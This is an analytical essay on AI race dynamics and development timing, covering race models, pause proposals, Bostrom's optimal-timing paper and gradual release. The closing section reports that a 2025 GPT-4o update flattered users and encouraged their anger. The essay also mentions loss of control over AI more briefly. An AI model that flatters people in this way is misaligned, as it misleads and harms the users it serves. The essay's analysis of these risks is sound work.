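Suppose first that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. All the teams choose the same s, and each has a 1/n chance of winning. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning instead of a rival is worth se to it, so it gains εse/µ. But it also adds ε to the chance of disaster in the cases where it would have won anyway, which costs it ε/n. Teams stop cutting corners when the gain equals the cost, at

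s = µ/(en),

or at total safety if this comes to more than 1.

Armstrong and colleagues also worked out what happens when each team knows its own capability, and when every team knows everyone's. Their formulas give these chances of disaster when µ is 2:

| Teams | Hostility (e) | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
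| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

More teams and more hostility usually raise the risk here. So does more information, because a team that knows it is weak, or that a rival is close behind, has more reason to skimp on safety. But if µ is 4, hostility is 0.5 and each team knows only its own capability, increasing the number of teams from two to five lowers the risk from 4.7% to 4.0%. Only weak teams take risks in that case, and a weak team is less likely to win against more opponents.

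### What a lead is worth in the model

When all teams know each other's capabilities, the most capable team always wins. If it leads the second team by Δ, it chooses a safety level of Δ/e, up to a maximum of 1. This supports the case for a careful leader, since doubling the lead doubles the leader's safety until it reaches that maximum.

The formula also shows how the second team's hostility, e, limits the leader's safety. To overtake a leader with safety s, the second team would have to cut its own safety to just below s − Δ. Winning would then be worth about s − Δ to it, and losing is worth (1 − e)s, so it has no reason to overtake only if s is no more than Δ/e. With a lead of 0.3, the leader can maintain safety of only 0.3 if its rival sees defeat as a disaster, but 0.6 if the rival sees it as half as bad. A leader can therefore become safer by giving its rivals less to fear from its victory.

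Under the same rules, a leader that cares only about avoiding disaster may do better by refusing to race. Suppose the leader is ahead by 0.3 and the only other team has a hostility of 1. If the leader races, its safety is 0.3 and the chance of disaster is 70%. If it publicly commits to total safety, the second team can win with safety just under 0.7 and has no reason to go lower, so the chance of disaster is only about 30%.

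This result depends on the rival fearing a disaster as much as the leader does and judging its own risk correctly. A reckless rival, like the one in the two-route example, might take no precautions. With more than two teams, the others would still be racing one another. So the case for a careful leader requires evidence both that the leader is careful and that the rivals misjudge the danger or don't mind it.

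### The price of safety

In this model, safety always costs speed, which is what the convergence thesis denies. We can allow for both views by changing the score to

c − ks,

where k is the price of safety. If k is 1, we have the original model. If k is zero or negative, every team chooses total safety, regardless of how many teams there are, how hostile they are or what they know. Raising s never lowers a team's chance of winning, and it makes the team's AI less likely to fail if it does win.

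In a race, then, the convergence thesis is a claim about the sign of k. If k is positive, competition can erode safety, though it doesn't always. Dividing the score by k gives the original race with µ/k in place of µ, so teams that know no capabilities choose

s = µ/(ken).

When µ is 2, five teams with a hostility of 1 still choose total safety if k is 0.4 or less. But if they know one another's capabilities, even a k of 0.1 leaves a 12% chance of disaster, because the top two teams are sometimes almost equally capable.

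A single value of k is also too simple, because some safety measures speed a team up and others slow it down. Suppose a team gets faster as s rises from 0 to 0.6 and slower as s rises further. No team would then go below 0.6, but competition could keep them all there, with a 40% chance of disaster. The thesis requires k to be zero or negative up to total safety, even for the last and most time-consuming measures.

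People who follow the companies closely disagree about whether k is positive or negative at today's level of safety. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, says that moving resources into safety would be "selfishly good" for individual labs, which he thinks are massively underinvesting. On that view, k is still negative, and a company only has to recognise its own interest. Benton (2026), in *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, agrees that companies underinvest but blames competition, because a company loses too much by falling behind. That would make k positive, and a company would need rules that also bind its rivals.

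The size of k matters too. According to *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China*, the blogger Scott Alexander estimated that the safety rules under discussion in the United States would add only 1–2% to developers' costs. The essay questions how he measured this, noting that the big labs already spend enormous sums on testing and monitoring. If 2% more cost meant 2% more time, a year-long project would finish about a week late. Even a company with only a month's lead would stay ahead after that delay, but it would fall behind if it stopped for six months of testing.

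The technology doesn't determine k by itself. Amodei's race to the top is an attempt to lower k by getting customers to reward safety, and governments can lower it by penalising developers who skip precautions.

### Luck and the losers

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager thought the original model was too pessimistic, because leading labs publish results that reveal their capabilities and still invest significantly in safety. They changed two of its assumptions. First, the more capable team is no longer certain to win. A decisiveness parameter sets how much capability affects the chance of winning, and when it is zero, every team is equally likely to win whatever it does. Real technology races also involve luck. For example, Soviet scientists discovered that graphite could be used in a nuclear reactor before Enrico Fermi built one with it, but they failed to apply the discovery.

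When luck matters a lot, cutting corners isn't worth the risk, and the race is perfectly safe. The risk almost always rises as the race becomes more decisive. Knowing everyone's capability makes the race more dangerous only when it is highly decisive. Otherwise, teams do better to reveal their capabilities than to keep them private. This is encouraging for anyone who wants to slow the race by agreement, since companies can't verify an agreement without disclosing a lot to one another or to an inspector.

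A careful developer has a good chance of winning by trying hard if effort reliably decides the race, but that is also when every developer has the strongest reason to cut corners. The race is safer when luck decides it, but then trying hard does little to put the careful developer in front.

The second change lets the losers' precautions also affect the risk. This makes weaker teams more careful, because their choices matter even if they lose. But each team also gets less of the benefit of its own caution, much as a country that cuts its carbon emissions shares the benefit with others. This effect is stronger, so overall risk rises. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that if losers can cause a disaster, governments should pay more attention to the leading developers, for instance by sharing safety knowledge with them. They also warn against relying too heavily on any one model, including their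 own.

### A lead for democracies

Amodei has argued for a careful leader among countries as well as companies. In a passage that the physicist Max Tegmark quotes in *The Hopium Wars*, he proposes that a coalition of democracies gain a clear lead in AI, even a temporary one. The coalition would secure its supply chain, scale up quickly and keep chips from its adversaries. It would use AI to achieve military superiority while offering to share the benefits with countries that supported it. He hopes its adversaries would eventually decide they were better off accepting the offer than continuing to compete.

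Tegmark thinks this strategy virtually guarantees that China will race too and that both sides will cut corners. Armstrong and colleagues' model partly supports this concern, because a coalition that promises military superiority gives its rival more reason to fear losing. Tegmark goes further and calls the contest a "suicide race". An arms race leaves the winner better off than the loser, but he expects both sides to lose massively if either finishes this one, because developers are closer to building AGI than to controlling it.

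He proposes that each country adopt safety standards for AI in its own interest, as it does for drugs and aircraft. Companies could sell AI tools that met the standards, but they would have to give quantitative evidence that an AGI was safe before deploying it, or before even developing it if it might be uncontrollable. The United States and China could then press other countries to follow.

One reader replied that countries need to agree not to race, which is different from one country staying out alone. If Tegmark is right about the danger, a country that stays out still suffers when its rival builds AGI. Another reader thought the main disagreement was over which outcome is more likely, losing control of AI or permanent authoritarian rule. If the two are equally bad, racing is worthwhile only if it lowers the chance of authoritarian rule by more than it raises the chance of losing control.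 Tegmark thinks loss of control is so likely that racing could hardly meet this condition, whereas Amodei gives much more weight to the danger of a Chinese lead.

### Is racing in a country's own interest?

In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue that racing is a mistake even for a country that cares only about itself. They say the case for racing rests on four assumptions: AGI is feasible soon, controlling it brings a decisive strategic advantage (enough power to dominate the world), national security depends on who gets that advantage, and some other country is racing or is likely to.

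They start with payoffs that favour racing and then correct them twice:

| A country's choice | Rival refrains | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Refrain | 3 | 0 |
| Race, as its supporters see it | 4 | 2 |
| Race, after both corrections | 3 | 1 |

The first correction lowers the value of racing when both sides race, because that adds to the risk of catastrophe. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list several dangers besides misaligned AI, including misuse by whoever controls AGI, a war to stop a rival from getting it, and a gradual transfer of power to AI systems. They also worry that AI could help a country locate its enemy's nuclear submarines, which would weaken nuclear deterrence. A careful developer that solved alignment would directly remove only the danger of misalignment. Reducing the other dangers requires laws and agreements, and a race leaves less time to make them.

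The second correction lowers the value of racing alone, because the winner might not be able to dominate anyone. Dominance could require a lead of many generations of AI, and a losing country could steal the leader's models or attack its data centres. Theft is also a problem for a careful leader, which can't use its lead to work on safety if a spy can erase that lead overnight.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy. However, even with their corrected payoffs, a country that races does no worse if its rival refrains and better if its rival races. Their case therefore depends on a separate point, which is that refraining makes the rival less likely to race. Suppose that the rival races with probability r if the country races and with probability q if it refrains. Racing is then worth 3 − 2r on average and refraining is worth 3 − 3q, so refraining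 is better only if

q < 2r/3.

If r is 90%, restraint has to bring the chance of the rival racing below 60%. The exact threshold means little, since only the order of the payoffs is meant seriously, but restraint does have to make the rival less likely to race. The case for restraint would be stronger if human extinction were much worse than domination by a rival, a possibility they set aside. A race between two countries could then be worse than losing, and restraint would be better even if the rival were certain to race.

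Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum consider two ways to influence a rival. In the first, a deterrence scheme proposed by Hendrycks and colleagues, states would threaten to sabotage or attack any project that aimed at superintelligence. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think this might gain some time, but that better chips and algorithms would eventually make large, easily targeted data centres unnecessary, and that a missile strike on one could lead to nuclear war. They prefer the second, agreements with verification and with penalties that would leave a violator worse off than complying. Such penalties would make k negative, because the careful developer would have the competitive advantage.

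### The companies ask for help

In 2026, many people inside the leading companies reached a similar view. In June, Anthropic said it would be good for the world to be able to slow or temporarily pause AI development. It expected to slow down itself if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same, according to a statement quoted by the Daily Caller News Foundation. OpenAI argued that democratic governments should set the rules and that no single company should decide the pace, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

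After the attack on Hugging Face, employees petitioned the US government in "Pacing the Frontier", which called for an international effort to develop tools for pacing AI and drew more than 1,200 signatures. According to Notebookcheck, the signatories included Amodei, Pachocki, Sutskever and DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg, and OpenAI and Anthropic later backed the petition as companies. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* reports that the signatories thought no lab could slow down alone because of "intense competitive pressure".

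This is evidence against the convergence thesis from people who know the work well. If the safest pace were also the fastest, a company could adopt it without asking others to do the same. The leading companies may have their own reasons to want a common rule, but many of the signatories don't run those companies.

Felstead (2026) warns in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that antitrust law might also prevent competitors from agreeing to a coordinated slowdown. The companies may therefore need the government's permission as well as its help.

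The first reactions from governments were discouraging. President Trump said that the United States was leading China in AI and that he wanted to keep it that way. TechRadar's *Pacing The Frontier* reports that China's government called the proposals "fearmongering" from a "Cold War playbook". Amodei's essay had warned that a Chinese lead would gravely endanger the world. That may be true, but it does not reassure China about an American victory. In 2025, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argued that no race to AGI had begun, partly because governments were investing little in the most advanced AI. That position is harder to defend now that Trump has written "Whoever wins AI, WINS!", as Mills (2026) reports in *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox*.

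Trump signed voluntary commitments, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, on 29 September. Reuters reported in December that six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Hiring auditors doesn't slow the companies down, but it could make a future slowdown easier to verify.

### Who checks the careful developer?

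Voluntary checks also lack legal force. Amodei compares the outside evaluators he is letting into Anthropic to the government supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf replies that bank supervisors are effective because the law requires banks to admit them and regulators can impose heavy fines. He expects the industry to capture its own inspectors if they lack that power.

He points to pay as one way this could happen. If evaluators earn as much as the company's own staff, the money will probably come from people with a stake in the company. If they earn a fifth as much, they will eventually apply for jobs at the company. He thinks the evaluators would end up like Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron before Enron collapsed. Auditors hired under the White House Accord could face the same pressure.

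Benton moved in the opposite direction, leaving Anthropic for METR because he wanted to hold AI companies to account. His move shows that close ties between the two groups can also give evaluators inside knowledge. But METR can't compel a company to act on what it finds. This limit matters a great deal for a careful leader, whose plan depends on slowing down just when continuing would be most profitable.

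### Should a company stop alone?

If governments won't act, a company that fears its own technology could stop developing it. In November 2026, Alexander argued against this in *Against SURA*. SURA stands for "stop unilaterally and raise awareness", and Mowshowitz (2026) quotes Alexander's definition in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*. SURA's supporters want worried companies to stop, worried employees to quit and worried countries to restrict AI, even if others carry on.

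Alexander's first choice is a global pause, which he calls Plan A. He thinks it probably won't happen, so people should also prepare for Plan C, which covers everything else. Vitalik Buterin's *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026) describes its steps. The companies that care most about alignment extend their lead, agree on a pause among themselves when AI is about to become really dangerous, and use the time to make one system as safe as possible. They release it at the last moment before the others catch up. Alexander fears that if these companies stop now, nobody will be in a position to carry out Plan C.

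Suppose, for illustration, that a global pause has a 10% chance of happening, and that humanity's chance of survival is 90% with a pause and 50% under Plan C. If one company's decision to stop raises the chance of a pause to 15%, it adds two percentage points to the overall chance of survival. The company should then stop unless doing so lowers the chance of survival under Plan C by more than about 2.4 points. People who agree that a pause is best can therefore disagree about stopping alone because they estimate its effects differently. Alexander thinks stopping would do great damage to Plan C and might even make a pause less likely. Mowshowitz thinks reasonable forms of SURA probably help Plan C too, though he isn't sure.

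Buterin objects that Plan C is functionally the same as an openly nationalistic plan to win the race. In both, people who think AI is dangerous and consider themselves the good side conclude that they should go faster. Every side can reason this way. If five companies each believe they are the most careful, at least four are wrong, but all five will race.

In *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race*, Pace (2026) quotes Alexander's reply that a mutual pause was his first choice and a pause among the most safety-minded companies his second. Alexander accepted that those companies might fail to agree. His reply answers the charge that he prefers racing, but Plan C still has no way to identify the careful companies or hold them to the pause. Nate Soares, another critic, isn't sure what the right choice is in these circumstances, but he argues in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (2026)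 that anyone who builds superintelligence because others would do it less safely has an even greater duty to try to change the situation.

A company could also pause and keep the option of resuming. Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, proposes that one frontier lab halt its capability research on its own terms, move the staff to alignment and products, invite others to join, and resume training if nobody does. The lab in his proposal would go first, whereas Anthropic has said it would expect to slow down if others verifiably did so too. Irving argues that a promise to pause if others do isn't necessarily easier to get from a company than a unilateral pause, because the company would have to act on ambiguous evidence about what its rivals were doing.

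Decker's objection still applies, since rivals could catch up during the trial. But the harm from that depends on how much the lead was worth. If CA23 is right that Anthropic will have less than a month to spend on alignment, a three-month trial would give up less than a month of safety work under Plan C and gain three months of it immediately. The company would lose some revenue and influence, and might have to follow a less careful leader for a while. With a lead of a year or more, it would have much more to lose by stopping, but it could also finish the trial and still be ahead.

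## Is waiting more dangerous than going ahead?

A company that pauses for three months also prolongs everyone's exposure to the world's other dangers. In that time, states could fight a nuclear war or someone could release an engineered pathogen, and about 170,000 people already die every day from disease, old age and other causes. Advanced AI might help with all of these, for instance by designing vaccines faster or by helping hostile states negotiate. If so, waiting has its own risks, and going ahead could be less dangerous even though AGI is risky. This argument doesn't depend on a rival or an overhang, so it would apply even to a single developer with complete control over the pace.

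### State risk and step risk

In his 2014 book, Bostrom distinguished two kinds of risk. State risk comes from being in a certain condition and grows the longer that condition lasts, like the risk of fire in a house with faulty wiring. Step risk comes from making a transition, such as rewiring the house, and doesn't depend on how long the owner waited first. Waiting always adds state risk, and it lowers step risk only if people use the time to make the transition safer.

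Suppose that the world without advanced AI has a yearly chance b of a catastrophe that ends civilisation, and that launching AGI after T years has a chance p(T) of causing one. If a successful AGI removes the background risk, the chance of surviving both the wait and the launch is

(1 − b)^T × (1 − p(T)).

Let b be 0.5%, and let p fall steadily from 20% to 10% over five years of safety work and then stay there.

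| Years of waiting | Chance of surviving the wait | Chance of surviving the launch | Chance of surviving both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 80% | 80% |
| 5 | 97.5% | 90% | 87.8% |
| 15 | 92.8% | 90% | 83.5% |
| 25 | 88.2% | 90% | 79.4% |

Five years is the best wait, because after that the launch gets no safer. But a developer who overshoots by ten years still does better than one who launches immediately. Waiting becomes worse than launching immediately only after about 23 years.

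Another year of waiting helps if (1 − b)(1 − p(T + 1)) is greater than 1 − p(T), which rearranges to

p(T) − p(T + 1) > b(1 − p(T + 1)).

Unless p is large, the right-hand side is close to b, so waiting another year helps only if it lowers p by more than roughly b. In the example, each of the first five years lowers p by two percentage points, which is four times b. An immediate launch would be safest only if b were above about 2.4% a year. At that rate, the world would have about a 9% chance of lasting a century.

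Even 0.5% a year is pessimistic, since it compounds to 39% over a century. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) cites an estimate that the natural risk of human extinction is below one in 870,000 a year. Nearly all of b must therefore come from human technology, and we have no long record from which to estimate that risk.

The formula also favors AGI by assuming that it removes the background risk entirely. If a yearly risk c remains after AGI, a year of waiting adds only about b − c to the total risk. If AI helped attackers more than defenders, c could exceed b, and waiting would be safer even if nobody did safety work. A developer with a reckless rival might adjust in the opposite direction, adding the risk from the rival's launch to b.

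Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, worked out when to stop waiting if p falls by a constant proportion r each year. The best moment comes when

p = b/(b + r).

If p falls by 10% a year and b is 0.1%, developers should wait until p is down to about 1%. But a government that cares only about its own survival, and expects a 1% chance each year of being destroyed in a war, would launch once p fell to about 9%. Binder points out that publishing a safety technique could therefore increase the danger. A technique that cut p from 12% to 8% would give this government a reason to launch immediately, long before the best moment for humanity.

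### Bostrom's case for an early launch

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) asks when launching superintelligence would be best for people alive today. He compares the decision to that of a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a dangerous operation, and rejects the comparison with Russian roulette, in which a healthy person takes a pointless risk.

He starts with a choice between launching now and never launching. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. He assumes that a successful superintelligence would hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which would give them about 1,400 years. If p is the chance that launching kills everyone, launching increases life expectancy when (1 − p) × 1,400 is more than 40, which is true for any p below about 97%. The limit is this high because the assumed gain in lifespan is so large.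 If AI medicine added only 20 years to the current 40, the limit would be 33%.

In the next version, developers can wait while safety work reduces the risk by a fixed fraction each year. People die at a rate of 1 in 40 a year before the launch and 1 in 1,400 a year after it. With a launch after t years, expected remaining life is

40(1 − e^(−t/40)) + 1,400 e^(−t/40)(1 − p(t)).

The first term is the time people can expect to live while they wait. The second multiplies 1,400 years by the chance of living to see the launch and surviving it. These are the delays that give the longest life expectancy:

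| Yearly fall in risk | 5% risk at first | 20% at first | 50% at first | 95% at first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | No delay | No delay | No delay | 31 years |
| 10% | No delay | 8 months | 9.4 years | 15.5 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.8 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 2.0 years |

(The paper has 14.3 years in the top right cell, but a reader who rebuilt the model found that this was a misprint.) When safety work is very slow, waiting achieves too little to justify the deaths in the meantime, unless the initial risk is very high. A short wait is enough when safety work is very fast, and the longest delays are warranted at speeds in between.

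Bostrom then changes how he values the outcomes while keeping his assumptions about AI the same. With a 20% initial risk that falls by 10% a year, the best delay is 8 months. It rises to 2.6 years if people value each later year 3% less than the one before. It falls to zero if life after AGI is also twice as good, and rises to 1.1 years if people also dislike gambling with their lives.

Bostrom also allows for safety work to speed up once researchers have an actual AGI to study. In one scenario, the risk falls at 10% a year for the five years before AGI exists, 70% a year for the next few months, 25% a year for the year after that, and then more slowly. If the risk starts at 20%, the best pause before the launch is under four months. If developers could also shorten the first five years, they would do best to skip them entirely and then pause for 1.3 years. Bostrom's motto is "swift to harbor,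 slow to berth", which is close to Altman's position on timelines and takeoff. The rates are guesses, and the results depend mostly on the assumed burst of safety progress once AGI exists.

Testing improves on any fixed schedule because developers can launch early if the system keeps passing and hold back if it fails. In the same scenario, but where developers are unsure how dangerous their AGI is, testing doubles the average pause from 1.5 to 3 years and lowers the risk at launch from 15.1% to 11.5%. In another scenario, it shortens the pause from 6.3 to 4.2 years. Testing works only if the people in charge are willing to act on a bad result.

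### Living longer is not the same as being safer

None of these delays is meant to minimise the risk of extinction. Bostrom says he originally planned to analyse that too, but left it for later because the paper was already long. The convergence thesis is about safety, so his results support it much less than they first appear to.

The difference comes from what counts as background risk. In Bostrom's model, waiting is expensive because 2.5% of the people alive today die each year. Those deaths are a terrible loss, but most of them are due to old age and illness, and humanity continues. Someone who wants humanity to survive should count only the dangers that could end it. With a 20% initial risk that falls by 10% a year, and an extinction risk from other causes of 0.5% a year, the two aims give very different answers:

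| Aim | Best wait | Risk at launch | Chance that humanity survives | Life expectancy of people alive today |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longest lives for people alive today | 8 months | 18.6% | 81% | 1,121 years |
| Best chance for humanity | 14 years | 4.5% | 89% | 952 years |

So a person could accept Bostrom's whole calculation and agree that launching early is more dangerous, but think the extra danger is worth it.

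Bostrom's death rate also exaggerates the harm of a short wait, even for people alive today. About 170,000 people die each day, which is about 62 million a year, or around 0.75% of the world's population. His model uses 2.5%, more than three times as much, because it spreads deaths evenly over time, when most come late in life. If I use 1% instead, which leaves some room for the group to grow older, the best wait in this case rises from eight months to between eight and nine years.

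Counting only people who are alive today also favours speed. If AI kills everyone, Bostrom's calculation includes the eight billion people who die but not the generations who would have followed them. A long wait deprives many living people of their chance of a 1,400-year life but does little to reduce the number of future people. Giving future people even a modest weight changes the result a great deal. When a LessWrong reader of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* assumed that people would give up 10% of their own life expectancy for the sake of later generations, the eight-month wait became 11 years.

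### What Bostrom's critics said

Olle Häggström, a mathematician who has long written about AI risk, was dismayed by the paper. In his reply, *Full speed ahead!*, he objects that Bostrom measures well-being and mostly ignores what people want. He thinks the average person wouldn't accept a 95%, 20% or even 1% chance of being killed by AI in 2030 in exchange for a life of 1,000 years. He would want a solid majority of the world's population to consent before anyone built superintelligence, and notes that Bostrom doesn't mention consent.

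Jan Kulveit made a similar point on LessWrong, that a count of healthy years leaves out ordinary people's wish for their children to be happy and the world not to end. Habryka went further, arguing that if only healthy years counted, every earlier generation should have staked everything on a slim chance of immortality. He suggested asking politicians how bad it would be if everyone became infertile but otherwise lived out happy lives. He thought nearly all of them would call it a catastrophe, although nobody alive would die any sooner.

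Bostrom answered that he was working out what one moral view implies and didn't endorse it as the whole truth. He also thought governments behave more as if they cared about their present citizens than as if they cared equally about everyone who might ever live. Both men could be right, because people can care much less about future generations than about themselves and still refuse to accept a large risk that there will be none.

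Another reader asked about ways to live longer without superintelligence. Bostrom accepts that these would matter. In the scenario with five years before AGI and a starting risk of 50%, the best pause grows from 1.3 years to 6.1 if the death rate drops to 1 in 1,400 between AGI's creation and its launch. The reader complained that Bostrom never estimates how likely such a breakthrough is. Bostrom replied that progress against ageing had been slow, but that AI short of superintelligence might speed it up. If it does, his argument for hurrying gets weaker as AI gets better at medicine.

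### How much risk is growth worth?

In a 2024 paper, the economist Charles Jones studied a related choice, in which AI makes people richer but carries a constant yearly risk of extinction. Bostrom summarises the paper as finding that the best time to stop depends heavily on how quickly extra income loses its value as people get richer.

Whether to go ahead depends on how much people value their lives relative to their income. Suppose that AI raises incomes by 10% a year and carries a 1% yearly risk of extinction. Another year is worth the risk as long as people value the gain in income more than 1% of everything they would lose by dying. If people today value a year of life at six times their yearly income, it is worth starting. They should stop when the multiple reaches ten, because 1% of ten times their income equals the 10% gain.

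If every doubling of income adds the same amount of satisfaction, people should stop running the AI after 40 years, when incomes would be about 55 times as high and there would be a 33% chance that humanity had died out. If each doubling adds only half as much as the one before, they should stop after four and a half years, at a total risk of about 4%. Jones found that people would accept much more risk if AI also lowered death rates, since they would then be risking lives to save lives. These results concern how much risk people should accept. Even when the benefits justify the risk, the AI in the example makes the world more dangerous every year it runs.

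### Can faster growth shorten a dangerous period?

Trammell and Aschenbrenner's argument is more relevant here because it is about safety itself. They suppose that the yearly risk of catastrophe depends on the level of technology. If humanity is passing through a "time of perils", with weapons that could destroy it and no reliable defences, it should want to get through quickly. At a risk of 0.4% a year, a 50-year dangerous period leaves an 82% chance of survival. Moving through the same technologies twice as fast shortens the period to 25 years and raises the chance to 90%. Stopping halfway would be worst, because any constant risk eventually produces a catastrophe.

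Faster growth may look reckless because it brings riskier technologies sooner, which raises the yearly risk at first. *AI acceleration*, a newsletter article that presents faster AI as the solution to AI risk, compares faster growth to crossing a dangerous area quickly instead of lingering there.

The case for going ahead depends on the dangerous period ending. Trammell and Aschenbrenner think it may, because rich people gain little from more consumption and have more to lose, so they spend more on safety. As incomes grew, risk would first rise and then fall. In a 2019 forum discussion, *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a reader objected that fear of conquest can lead states to build dangerous weapons however rich they are. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) also gives lack of coordination as a reason risk might not fall.

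Everything that affects the risk also has to speed up together. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give a counterexample in which safety measures improve on their own schedule and the yearly risk is A/(1 + t)², where A is the level of technology and t is time. If A grows as the square root of 1 + t, the total risk stays finite and humanity has about a 14% chance of surviving forever. If A grows as (1 + t) to the power 1.5, that chance is zero. Speeding up AI while laws and alignment research continue at their old pace is much closer to this counterexample than to a case where everything speeds up together.

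The third condition concerns the kind of risk. In slides from January 2025, Trammell and Aschenbrenner consider risk that comes from developing technology rather than from having it. Let the yearly risk be proportional to the speed of progress raised to a power ζ. If policy doesn't respond, going twice as fast multiplies the total risk over a given stretch of technology by

2^(ζ − 1).

For pure state risk, ζ is 0 and doubling the speed halves the total risk. If each new technology is a separate gamble with fixed odds, ζ is 1 and speed doesn't affect the total. If gambles are more dangerous when people take them close together, ζ is above 1 and going faster increases it.

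AGI seems to belong in the last group, at least while alignment is unsolved. A developer who trains three generations of AI in a year has less time to learn from the first before starting the third. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that speed could raise or lower this kind of risk, though they think a good policy response would make going faster safer in more cases.

In the December 2025 version of the paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner conclude that the growth rate with the lowest total risk is typically above zero and "may easily be high". This is a good argument against permanent stagnation, but it doesn't show that the fastest possible rate is the safest. A developer who exceeds the safest rate is again trading safety for speed.

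### When AI is the background risk

In Bostrom's argument, the dangers of waiting come mostly from disease and other causes of death. Existing AI could also be a source of danger. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) applies the two kinds of risk to AI itself. A model in use might turn against people in any month, which is a state risk, and each advance to a stronger model adds a step risk. Slowing down spreads the same advances over more months, so by itself it adds state risk and leaves step risk unchanged. If the models in use carry a 1% monthly risk of catastrophe, a year without advances adds a risk of about 11%.

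This is a real objection to a pause in which companies keep selling their most dangerous models and do no safety research. It also suggests pausing before those models are in wide use, or restricting them during the pause, which is possible because people can switch off a model, unlike old age.

Gan's model includes a better use of the delay, in which a company first puts all its computing power into safety research and then resumes development at the original pace. Because its computing power quadruples each year, a company that starts a year late can carry out the original research programme with an eighth of its computing power instead of half. It can use most of the rest to make the next models safer.

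The example uses judgements from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, which put the risk of catastrophe at 75% for an 18-month takeoff at full speed. Gan's plan cuts this to 8% with a delay of no more than a year, and customers lose 13% of the value they would have received over five years.

The result depends on how much a month of safety research reduces the danger, which nobody has measured. Gan assumes that a company using all its computing power for safety could halve the danger about every three months. Keeping the monthly risk close to 1% would then take at least 17 months of such work, out of the 30 available. If the research were less than 57% as productive as Gan assumes, no plan could keep the risk that low without a longer delay.

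## Does releasing AI early and in small steps make it safer?

How much a month of safety research achieves may depend on who is using the model. OpenAI has long argued that developers learn things from real users that they can't learn in a laboratory. If so, a company that holds back a finished model wastes some of the time it gains. A developer has roughly four options:

| Strategy | What the developer learns | Who can prepare | Who bears the first risks | Effect on rivals |
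|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent public release | How millions of people use and misuse the model | Everyone | The public | Shows them what works and what sells |
| Selected users first | How experts in a few fields use it | The people the developer picks | Those users and their customers | A later and weaker signal |
| Internal use, late release | How its own staff and agents use it | The company and anyone it tells | Staff, and anyone the model can reach online | Little signal, but the developer itself may speed up |
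| Straight to superintelligence, without products | What its own experiments show | Hardly anyone | Staff, then users of a very powerful first product | Little signal until late |

### OpenAI's case for gradual release

In 2023, OpenAI wanted to deploy weaker systems first so that people would face fewer situations with only "one shot to get it right". It expected that users would find problems while the stakes were fairly low, and that governments could regulate systems they had already seen. The company said it would change its plans significantly if the downsides of release outweighed the benefits, for instance if releases helped malicious users or accelerated an unsafe race.

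Two years later, OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* explained what this argument assumes. The company once expected AGI to arrive as a sudden jump from toy systems to world-changing ones. On that view, current models are mostly useful for practice, and developers should treat them with far more caution than their abilities warrant. OpenAI says it did this in 2019 with GPT-2, a text generator it initially withheld for fear of misuse. It now sees AGI as one point in a series of steadily more useful systems, and concludes that the way to make the next system safe is to learn from the current one.

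The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel makes a similar case from engineering. Aircraft and the Linux operating system became more reliable mostly because people used them, noticed failures and corrected them. He couldn't think of another field in which people had made something safe mainly by thinking about it.

The comparison works as long as people survive the failures and learn from them. Small steps don't guarantee this, since a bridge loaded one kilogram at a time can still collapse. They help if cracks appear before the collapse, so the argument depends on weaker AI systems showing signs of the faults that would make stronger ones dangerous. OpenAI itself calls lessons from earlier models "useful but not definitive" for later ones.

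The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *A response to OpenAI’s “How we think about safety and alignment”* draws the opposite conclusion from the same uncertainty. It argues that if superintelligence has a decent chance of causing human extinction, developers should wait to build it until they know how to avoid that. This is a very strong argument against trial and error with superintelligence, but a much weaker one against releasing a chatbot. OpenAI still needs a way to tell when it has moved from building chatbots to building superintelligence.

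According to Fortune (2025), Miles Brundage, who used to head policy research at OpenAI, worried that the company's post subtly favoured releasing a model unless somebody had incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger. Nobody can produce such evidence about an undiscovered fault. He also accused OpenAI of rewriting its history. The company released GPT-2 in stages over about nine months, which makes it an odd example of the approach that gradual release replaced. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) later wrote that the worry about GPT-2 was misplaced but had led the company to discover "iterative deployment", its name for gradual release.

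### What public use reveals

In April 2025, public use quickly exposed a fault in GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. An update made it flatter people excessively and encourage their anger and doubts. Users complained, and OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days after launching it. The results had looked good in the company's usual tests and in a trial with a small number of users. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and released the update.

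OpenAI learned something from this release, but feedback from earlier users had also contributed to the fault. The update had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training, which OpenAI believed had weakened the signal that limited flattery. The fault was also common and easy to see.

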